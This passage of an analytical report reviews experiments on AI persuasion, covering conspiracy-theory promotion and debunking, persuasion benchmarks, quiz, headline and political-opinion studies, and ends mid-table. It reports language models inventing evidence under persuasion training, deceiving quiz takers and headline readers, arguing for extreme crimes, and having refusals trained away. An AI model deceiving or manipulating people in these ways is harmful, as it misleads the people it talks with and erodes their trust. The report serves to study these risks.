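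An operator may also weaken the constraint without meaning to. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London court cases. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the models earned rewards for making an AI juror more confident that the defendant was guilty. When facing a stubborn juror, the models invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after 100 rounds of training.

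Some of the models had a prompt that described acceptable and unacceptable tactics. At first this reduced the number of unacceptable tactics by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, but the benefit faded as training rewarded only persuasion. The models kept using the prohibited tactics even though their written reasoning showed that they could identify them. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence with near-perfect accuracy also barely helped.

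Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic worked better. The models used less than half as many of these tactics, although they lost much of the gain in persuasiveness. Most of the improvement came from less coercion, such as pressing the juror to change its mind. False and misleading statements were harder to get rid of. These were small models arguing with another AI, so the numbers may not carry over to large models talking to people. But a company that trains a sales or campaign chatbot purely on how many people it persuades would create the same incentive, and shouldn't count on a line in the prompt to keep it truthful.

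A developer can instead train truthfulness into the model, where an operator can't simply delete it. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories even when its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Anyone able to retrain a model may still be able to remove this protection, as the researchers did with GPT-4o's refusals for Study 1.

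## Four newer models and what people would post online

Costello and colleagues added Study 4 to their paper in July 2026. The first three studies had used versions of GPT-4o and measured what people privately believed. Study 4 compared four newer models and also measured what participants said they would post about their theory on social media. It showed that GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories.

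The 1,272 participants were again American adults who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing. Software randomly assigned each person to one of four models and to the promoting or debunking condition, forming eight groups of about 160 people on average. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, all with their developers' default guardrails. Google upgraded its model to Gemini 3.1 Pro during data collection, so some of the Gemini results come from that version. As in Studies 1 and 2, the system prompt told the model to argue as a confident expert and permitted it to invent evidence for either side, so any restraint had to come from the model's own training.

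### Results by model

| Model | Belief change, promoting condition | Belief change, debunking condition | Compliance when told to promote | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | Fell | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 94% | 82.1% |

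The last column comes from the same automated fact-check as in the first three studies.

Claude, Gemini and Grok were persuasive in both directions. On average, promoting raised belief by 20.1 points and debunking lowered it by 20.3, so the two effects were roughly equal, as they were with GPT-4o. Claude was about 6 points better at promoting than at debunking, and Gemini was about 9 points better at debunking. The published confidence intervals imply margins of error of roughly 5 and 8 points for these differences, so each is only just larger than chance could easily produce.

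Part of Gemini's gap may also come from the 12% of promoting conversations in which it did not comply. If those conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average, as GPT-5.2's did, the remaining 88% would have raised it by about 20 points, similar to the increase from Grok's.

These effects are considerably larger than GPT-4o's 12 or 13 points. The newer models may be better at persuasion, but they also wrote about twice as much as standard GPT-4o (around 2,580 words per conversation), and the typical conversation lasted 9.6 minutes instead of 5.7. The participants were also about 12 years younger on average than those in Studies 1 and 2. Nobody varied these factors separately, so the larger effects can't be credited to the models alone.

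Claude produced the largest rise in belief, although fewer than half of its claims were false, compared with more than four fifths of Gemini's and Grok's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but the result fits the earlier finding that promoting a belief doesn't depend on filling a conversation with falsehoods.

### Why GPT-5.2 lowered belief when told to raise it

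GPT-5.2 openly refused to promote the theory in 15.6% of the promoting conversations and argued against it in 62.5%, so most people in its promoting group effectively had a debunking conversation.

A rough calculation suggests that these conversations worked about as well as deliberate debunking. Suppose that the refusals left belief unchanged and that the 21.4% of conversations in which GPT-5.2 complied raised belief by 10 points. If *d* is the average change in the rest, then:

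0.214 × 10 + 0.156 × 0 + 0.625*d* = −14.0

This makes *d* about −26 points, close to the fall Gemini produced when told to debunk. If the refusals also lowered belief, perhaps because the model explained why the theory was wrong, *d* would be smaller.

Since nearly all the theories were false, Study 4 can't show whether GPT-5.2 judged each one on the evidence or was trained to oppose anything that looks like a conspiracy theory. A model trained that way would also talk people out of true theories such as Watergate. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to include enough real conspiracies.

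The newer models may also have changed how people rated the AI. Participants in the earlier studies rated the promoting AI more favourably. But when Costello and colleagues pooled the compliant conversations from all four studies, the debunking AI scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of argument strength, informativeness, collaborativeness and impartiality. The paper's discussion still describes the promoting AI as the better rated. If the earlier and pooled results are both right, people must have rated the newer models much higher for debunking than for promoting.

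### How the researchers scored compliance

Costello and colleagues used the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation to classify compliance automatically. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced this evaluation to measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The evaluator, a separate language model, receives the claim, the side the AI was supposed to argue, the conversation so far and the AI's latest message. It outputs 1 if that message makes any attempt to persuade the user in the intended direction, and 0 otherwise. A second check looks for explicit refusals.

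To test the evaluator, three researchers labelled a sample of messages themselves. The evaluator agreed with the majority of them 84% of the time. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The evaluator's kappa was 0.66. With 84% observed agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 53%, and that the evaluator got about two thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement. The three researchers sometimes disagreed with each other too. They had left out refusals, which are easy to label, and deliberately included many unusual messages, so the evaluator probably does better on ordinary ones.

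The score is a poor measure of how hard a model tried. A half-hearted message with one argument for a theory counts as compliance, just as a passionate one does. When Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade at varying intensities, the evaluator identified the right level 86% of the time when there were two levels, but only 2% when there were a hundred.

As in Study 3, the evaluator scored only the first substantive message, so the scores don't reflect any change later in the conversation. When Kowal and colleagues let conversations run for ten rounds, attempts to persuade became less common as the discussion drifted. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models told to argue for a false claim abandoned their position altogether in 8.0% of conversations, compared with 1 of 1,467 when the claim was true. They did so more often when the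 person had disagreed with them at the start (11.0%) than when the person had agreed (2.6%).

Almost half of these concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. It reaches half its day-10 size on day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. A conspiracy theory rarely contradicts itself that plainly, so models may find it easier to keep defending one. But Study 4's participants were unsure and some will have pushed back, so the 97% for Claude and 94% for Grok may overstate how often those models argued for the theory throughout the conversation.

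### What models will argue for

Kowal and colleagues turned their evaluation into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It has 600 claims in six categories, including harmless opinions, conspiracy theories and statements urging extreme crimes such as torture and mass murder. Nobody could ethically test the last category on real people, so GPT-4o plays a person who starts with a belief rating of 20 or lower. The benchmark therefore measures models' willingness to persuade, but not how people would respond.

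In 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 tried to promote conspiracy theories almost every time. GPT-4o argued for extreme crimes in 59 of 100 conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did so about 30% of the time. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same crimes. The guardrails of the time evidently covered requests to help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit it. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o to remove its refusals, it argued for extreme crimes in 93% to 100% of conversations, depending on the crime.

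In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme crimes, and declined 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about extreme crimes, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests about extreme crimes. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason more before answering, its compliance on extreme crimes fell from about 90% to about 25%. The setting made no difference to the other two models, which already refused nearly all of those requests.

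These results don't fit well with Study 4's. GPT-5.1 usually agreed to promote conspiracy theories in the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 usually declined in Study 4. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with Opus 4.5 declining 15% to 20% of requests in the benchmark and Opus 4.6 declining only 3% in Study 4. The developers may have changed the models between versions. The prompts also differed, and Study 4's explicit permission to invent evidence may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to decline. A result for one model and one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the next version will behave.

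Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, seem no more cautious. In a January 2026 course project, Begmuratov ran part of the benchmark on four of them, and they tried to promote conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

### Later models and the developers' own statements

Developers have since replaced all four models in Study 4. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026) tested some of their successors in a simulated social network, where a model was asked to write a post supporting a made-up claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 13 of 540 claims and Claude Opus 5 for three, while GPT-5.5 never refused.

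GPT-5.5's score is no evidence that GPT-5.2's restraint has become standard. But it doesn't mean that OpenAI has abandoned that restraint, because the test counted only explicit refusals, and GPT-5.2 had usually argued against the theory without refusing. A made-up claim in a simulation may also seem less harmful than a conspiracy theory told to a real person.

The developers' published rules in 2025 were stricter than their models' behaviour. According to Kowal and colleagues, OpenAI's rules required the assistant to make only correct factual claims and never aim to persuade the user. Google's rules prohibited inaccurate content that could cause significant real-world harm, so a theory about Bigfoot might not breach them. Anthropic's rules prohibited its models from encouraging illegal, violent or unethical behaviour, but did not mention persuasion directly.

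Google DeepMind (2026) has since added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, to track models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. Kowal and colleagues report that when Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for this, the company found it more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors but saw no evidence that the model was more effective. Kowal and colleagues think it probably was, because the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled. The margins of error were too wide for the data to support either conclusion well.

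Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new test on election integrity. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 went along more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged the claims to be low-harm. It might judge many conspiracy theories that way, since one more person suspecting that the moon landings were faked does no obvious damage.

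Anthropic also tested how well a version without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and had become too easy to be informative. None of these tests repeats Study 4, so they don't show how often or how well the newest models would promote a conspiracy theory to real people.

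### The posting task

Before the conversation, participants in Study 4 wrote a hypothetical public social media post about their theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. After the conversation and their second belief rating, they wrote and rated a new post. Nobody published anything, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to induce people to spread conspiracy theories.

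Five language models from different developers then rated each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median rating. The models were not told which condition the writer had been in. One researcher also scored 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models on whether the writer was for or against the theory in 87% of them.

The main measure combined the post's stance with the chance of its being shared:

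weighted score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing ÷ 100

A post with a stance of 80 and a 60% likelihood of sharing scores 30 × 0.6 = 18. If the same person later writes a post with a stance of 30 and a 70% likelihood of sharing, it scores −20 × 0.7 = −14. A strongly worded post that nobody would share scores 0, since it wouldn't affect what other people read.

Costello and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the share of people who would probably post for or against the theory. They counted a post if its author's likelihood of sharing it was above 50 and its stance was on the relevant side of 50.

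| Condition and model | Change in pro-conspiracy posting | Change in anti-conspiracy posting |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking, all models | −23.9 percentage points | +22.2 percentage points |
| Promoting, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 | −5.5 |
| Promoting, Grok 4 | +8.5 | No significant change |
| Promoting, Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 | No significant change |
| Promoting, GPT-5.2 | −20.8 | Significant rise |

Debunking reduced the number of people who would have posted in favour of their theory by about 24 in every 100, and increased the number who would have posted against it by about 22. Promoting had much less effect on posting, even with Claude and Grok, which had moved private beliefs slightly further when promoting than when debunking.

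None of the three rises in pro-conspiracy posting was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's came close (*p* = 0.057 and 0.061). By a rough calculation that combines all three models, rises this consistent would occur less than 2% of the time if promotion had no effect. Promotion therefore probably persuaded some people to post in favour of their theory, but far fewer than debunking persuaded to stop.

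### Three to one or twenty-eight to one

Costello and colleagues report that debunking shifted what people would post roughly three times as far as promoting did in conversations where the model complied, and 28 times as far across all conversations.

The difference comes mostly from GPT-5.2. Its promoting conversations made people less willing to post in favour of their theory, which cancelled out nearly all of the increase from the other models. The simpler measure makes this easy to see:

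| Promoting conversations included | Average rise in pro-conspiracy posting | Fall from debunking divided by this rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Grok | 7.1 points | About 3 |
| All four models | 0.1 points | About 170 |

This only approximates the researchers' calculation, which used individual conversations and kept the few in which GPT-5.2 complied. But it shows why the larger ratio is a poor measure of how much stronger debunking is. Dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result, and a small change in that number can turn a ratio of 28 into 170. If GPT-5.2 had lowered belief slightly more when asked to promote a claim, the average effect of promotion would have been negative and the ratio meaningless.

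The ratio of three to one is more useful for estimating what happens when a model follows its instructions. As in Study 3, though, the conversations where the model complied may have involved more plausible theories, which people might also be more willing to post about. The ratio for all conversations avoids this problem because everyone stays in their randomly assigned group, but it applies only to this mix of four models.

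### Why people might believe a theory but not post it

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. They cite earlier research in which most people did not want to share inaccurate content and sharing false stories damaged people's reputations. Someone whose belief rating rises from 50 to 70 still has considerable doubt and may not want to risk looking foolish. If the rating falls to 30 instead, the person is equally unsure but risks little by saying that a conspiracy theory is probably wrong.

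The correlation between change in belief and change in posting was 0.41 in the promoting condition and 0.34 in the debunking condition, so belief change accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in posting change. Even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side, debunking shifted the weighted score 9.7 points further than promoting did. Hearing good objections may make people more cautious about repeating a theory they still partly believe.

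The results may also depend on how many participants would already have shared a post in favour of the theory before the conversation. Promotion couldn't turn these people into new sharers, but debunking could make them no longer willing to share. If there were many of them, fewer people could be counted as changed by promotion on the simpler measure.

The main weakness is that participants only said what they would post. Costello and colleagues cite studies in which people's stated willingness to share content predicted what they actually shared. They also argue that participants who wanted to please the researchers would have followed the AI's lead in both conditions, so politeness can't explain why only debunking had a large effect on posting. That answers the objection about politeness, but participants may also have wanted to look sensible to the researchers. This would make them understate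 their willingness to post conspiracy theories without affecting their willingness to post against such theories.

How a post affects its author's reputation also depends on where it appears. An anonymous account has little reputation to lose, and in a group of believers, a post in favour of the theory may improve its author's standing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in behaviour as well as belief, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Similar measurements of real posting would show whether people are as cautious online as they were in the Study 4 survey. That caution would offer little protection against an operator who has a model write the posts instead of people.

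## True and false persuasion about quiz answers, headlines and politics

Experiments with quizzes and headlines include both true and false statements, so they can separate the effect of truth from the effect of supporting or disputing a claim, which the conspiracy experiments couldn't do. Most questions of political opinion have no correct answer, but some very large studies of political persuasion by AI show how a model's accuracy changes as it becomes more persuasive.

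### Right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a quiz while a chat partner tried to influence their answers. The paper first appeared under a slightly different title, with Schoenegger as first author. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with another participant and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ten questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers.

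For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
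|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |

The changes are relative to the solo quiz takers, who got 70.2% right.

Claude both raised and lowered quiz scores more than the paid humans did. Its deceptive arguments lowered scores by 2.9 points more than its truthful ones raised them, but this difference could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the difference a margin of error of almost 7 points, mainly because the gain and the loss are both measured against the score of only 180 solo quiz takers. If that score were 1.5 points too low, the actual gain would be 1.5 points smaller and the actual loss 1.5 points larger.

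Even a very precise experiment of this kind would be hard to interpret, because quiz takers knew or guessed the right answer 70.2% of the time without help. A truthful persuader could therefore correct at most 29.8% of answers, while a deceptive one could change up to 70.2% from right to wrong.

| Per 100 answers | Truthful Claude | Deceptive Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that could change in that direction | 29.8 | 70.2 |
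| Net number that changed | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Share that changed | 41% | 22% |

By this measure, truthful persuasion worked nearly twice as well. But the measure somewhat understates the effect of deception, because quiz takers knew some of the 70.2 correct answers and guessed the others. If they either know an answer or guess, and half of all guesses are right, a score of 70.2% means that they knew 40.4 answers in every 100 and guessed 59.6, getting 29.8 right and 29.8 wrong. If persuasion only affects guesses, truthful Claude corrected 41% of the wrong guesses, and deceptive Claude changed 51% of the right ones to wrong. Which kind of persuasion looks stronger therefore depends on whether people who know an answer count as open to persuasion.

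Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. This gap overstates truth's advantage, because most of it would exist without any persuasion. Solo quiz takers chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.

The 88.6% also doesn't match the 82.4% accuracy, although the two should be equal because a truthful persuader argues for the correct answer. The two calculations must have treated some questions differently. If the accuracy were 88.6% and the solo score stayed the same, truthful persuasion would have raised accuracy by about 18 points, which is more than deception lowered it.

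A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5. That difference is probably too large to be chance, but people who took the quiz alone had scored 75.3%, which left even less room for improvement. Truthful persuasion still had the larger effect relative to the room for change, producing 34% of the possible gain, while deceptive persuasion produced 23% of the possible loss. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and suggest using harder questions, so that people working alone would score closer to 50%.

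### Learning to distrust the AI

People's responses to Claude over the course of the quiz gave a clearer sign of a truth advantage. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of quiz takers who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the tenth. The share did not fall significantly when Claude argued for right answers. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while human persuaders were about as effective at the end of the quiz as at the start.

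Quiz takers may have trusted the AI less after catching it arguing for something they knew was wrong. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The analysis was exploratory, and some of this difference may reflect who these people were, since people who resist one bad argument are probably better at resisting the next.

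Participants in the conspiracy experiments had less opportunity to learn this way, because they had one conversation about one theory and the AI never changed sides. In the studies with GPT-4o, trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that argued against it. People may need to see an AI make claims they can check before its inaccuracy lowers their trust in it.

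The quiz also suggests one reason deception can work as well as it does. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the humans, and more often used words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". This wording statistically accounted for part of its advantage over humans. A model can sound certain whether or not it is right, so people who take confidence as a sign of knowledge will be easier to persuade of both true and false answers.

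### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their rating. For 289 people, the feedback was only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". The other 300 also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

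One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour.

The published regression implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headline and feedback | Honest AI | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|
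| False headline, label only | 1.68 | 2.39 |
| False headline, label and explanation | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| True headline, label only | 3.62 | 2.61 |
| True headline, label and explanation | 3.77 | 2.36 |

A deceptive label did most of the damage, and an explanation made it worse. People who saw deceptive explanations ended up rating false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones. (The paper's text gives a larger effect of deceptive labels on true headlines, 1.72 points, but this is only one term of the regression. Adding the other relevant term gives 1.01.)

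Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and it has the same problem as the quiz. People who already doubt a false headline can't change their ratings much more when an honest AI agrees with them.

If nearly everyone who changed their rating moved in the AI's direction, the paper's figures imply that people started at roughly 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones.

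| Explanation | Average change | Distance to the end of the scale | Share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, disputing a false headline | 0.39 | 0.98 | 40% |
| Deceptive, supporting a false headline | 0.68 | 3.02 | 23% |
| Honest, supporting a true headline | 0.54 | 1.73 | 31% |
| Deceptive, disputing a true headline | 0.94 | 2.27 | 41% |

Measured in scale points, deceptive explanations had a larger effect than honest ones on both kinds of headline. Measured as a share of how far belief could have moved, explanations that disputed a headline did better than those that supported one, and the disputing ones worked equally well whether they were honest or deceptive. This hints that disputing a claim may be easier than supporting one. If so, the debunking AI in the conspiracy experiments had an easier task.

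This is only a hint, though, because the two roles had about equal effects when measured in points, and there is no obviously correct way to compare a small movement near the end of a scale with a larger one near the middle. The study also used only 28 headlines, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

### When the explanation doesn't support the conclusion

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's label was correct. Even an entirely true explanation can be invalid. For example, a bus tour in support of abortion rights does not guarantee that anyone announced an "Abort-a-Palooza".

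Logically invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines. In the published regression, a deceptive AI raised ratings of false headlines by 0.92 points with a valid explanation and by 0.57 with an invalid one. These figures suggest that invalid explanations had more than half the effect of valid ones, although the paper's discussion describes them as having no effect on belief in false headlines. For true headlines, a deceptive AI lowered ratings by about 1.2 points whether or not its explanation was valid.

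People therefore seem to notice some bad reasoning, but mostly when it supports something doubtful. Noticing it wouldn't help against an AI that reasons correctly from invented facts, though it might help a little against paltering, where the conclusion doesn't follow. The valid explanations may also have been more convincing for other reasons, because the researchers didn't keep everything except validity the same.

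People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly harder to mislead. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after reading deceptive explanations.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also covers about 600 people who rated trivia statements. Deceptive labels misled them too, but explanations had no measurable additional effect. The trivia results need some caution because the example in the paper has its labels reversed. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

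### What makes political conversations persuasive

Researchers can score quiz answers and judgments about headlines as right or wrong, but they usually can't do this with political opinions, which also depend on values. Two people can agree on every relevant fact about a proposed British tax rise and still disagree about whether to support it, because one cares more about better public services and the other about lower bills. Researchers can still check the claims an AI makes about the tax. Political experiments can therefore test whether an AI persuades better when its evidence is accurate, but they can't directly test whether it persuades better when it argues for the truth.

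Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, who discussed political issues with one of 19 models or joined a comparison group. The experiments covered 707 positions on those issues, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Opinion moved about 9 to 12 points more with some of the strongest models than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

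The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, in open-weight models | 2.3 points | −2.2 |
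| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | −16 in the newer GPT-4o |
| Training open-weight models to copy persuasive conversations | 0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each draft reply would change a person's opinion, then used it to choose among the drafts. Scale mattered less, as using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.

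Telling the model about the participant in advance added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that a model doesn't need a psychological profile of someone to persuade them. The result doesn't show that responding to a person's own reasons is useless, because even a model with no advance information could do that during the conversation.

The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. This fits the finding that facts drive debunking. Instructing the model to use facts also worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Conversations moved opinion about three points more than a 200-word message by the same model, but they also contained more material.

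### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An automated fact-checker again scored the models' claims, but with a stricter cut-off of 50 instead of 40. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims passed, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

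In the version of the paper accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%.

It would be easy to conclude that the false claims did the persuading, but the number of true claims also rose:

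| Claims per conversation | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Accurate (approximate) | 4.7 | 15.7 |

An AI that makes four times as many claims will usually make more false ones, even if nobody wants it to lie. It may start with what it knows well and then move on to details it is less sure of.

The researchers tested this in two ways. One was to compare conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. Suppose models made 20 claims per conversation in two conditions, and three were false in the first and eight in the second. If falsehood itself persuaded people, they should have changed their opinions more in the second condition. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind in any of the three experiments.

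The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. The estimated effect was 0.7 points smaller, which could be chance. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40.

Overall, the evidence favours the by-product explanation, but it doesn't show that false claims are harmless or ineffective. A false claim may persuade about as well as a true one. If every claim adds 0.3 points whether or not it is accurate, a model that has run out of good evidence can become more persuasive by inventing claims. Someone who wanted to persuade as many people as possible would then have a reason to use false claims.

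This may be why the truth constraint weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories while accuracy seemed to matter so little in politics. Most political positions have some true evidence supporting them, so a model can make many claims without inventing any. It would run out of true claims much sooner if it argued that governments secretly spray people from aircraft. This explanation is a guess, because the truth constraint changed other things besides accuracy.

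### Elections in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied opinions about candidates instead of policies. They ran preregistered experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. In each, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The conversations significantly changed people's candidate preferences, by more than video adverts typically do. The researchers also tested persuasion about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

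Facts and evidence, such as those about policy, again persuaded people more than arguments about personality did, according to Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the right-wing candidate. In the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that this kind of persuasion can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when models are instructed to be truthful, because the models have more information about some subjects than others. The unevenness could also come from errors in the models' training text or from a political lean in the fact-checking.

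This result shows that telling a model to be truthful may constrain one side of a political argument more than the other. It doesn't show whether inaccurate claims persuade better, because the AI's arguments for the right-wing and left-wing candidates also concerned different people and policies, and voters started with different opinions of the candidates. Even if one side's AI had persuaded more people, any of these differences could have explained it.

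### Political opinions a month later

Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants about the same issues again after a month. In conversations with GPT-4o about ten issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and for a wider set of issues 42% remained. The immediate effect was about nine points, so between three and four points lasted the month. These figures cover only people who answered the follow-up.

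According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, about a third of the effect in the election study remained after more than a month. It is encouraging that the studies agree, because they covered different countries and one was about candidates while the other was about policies.

Political opinions therefore seem to return towards their starting point much faster than the conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 experiment, where nearly all of the reduction remained after two months. The persistence of political persuasion is closer to the lower estimate from the study of antisemitic theories, in which about half of the effect lasted five weeks. This may be because people keep hearing arguments about taxes or candidates from both sides, while few come across new evidence about the moon landings. It may also be because a rebuttal can remove a believer's main reason for accepting a conspiracy theory,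 whereas a political argument is usually one consideration among many.

These follow-ups don't show whether opinions last longer when they are based on accurate claims, because the published durability figures combine accurate and inaccurate conversations. Opinions based on inaccurate claims should fade faster if people later discover that the claims were false and discount them, but the combined averages can't show this.

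### Where truth had an edge

Truth had the clearest advantage in the quiz, where people became less willing to follow an AI that argued for wrong answers but kept following it when it was right. They had several chances to compare its arguments with what they already knew. The headline study showed a smaller sign of the same kind of resistance, as bad reasoning weakened the case for false headlines.

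False persuasion had a larger effect in points than true persuasion on headlines, and in the quiz with DeepSeek. Most of this difference probably arose because people were largely right to begin with, so an honest AI had less to correct. The difference is therefore poor evidence that lies are more convincing. It still matters for how much harm an AI can do, because people who mostly understand a subject have more true beliefs for a deceptive AI to damage than false ones for an honest AI to correct.

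In the political studies, accurate evidence was not detectably more or less persuasive than inaccurate evidence when the number of claims was the same. A model could persuade people by giving them a lot of relevant information, which they had little chance to check during a nine-minute conversation.

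## Whether false beliefs last as long as corrected ones

Costello and colleagues followed people for two months after an AI had debunked their conspiracy theories, and found that nearly all of the drop in belief remained. Nobody has done the same for people an AI has talked into a conspiracy theory. In the 2026 experiments, an AI promoted conspiracy theories to some participants, but Costello and colleagues corrected all of those participants before they left, so we don't know how long the rise in belief would have lasted.

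The researchers had a good ethical reason to correct the false beliefs. Without the correction, hundreds of people would have left the study more convinced of something false, and for two months they could have acted on it or repeated it to their friends.

### The corrective conversation

Participants in the promoting condition first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false claims. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the full transcript of the first conversation and the system prompt that had told the first AI to promote the theory, and instructed it to identify and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated their belief a third time.

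| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
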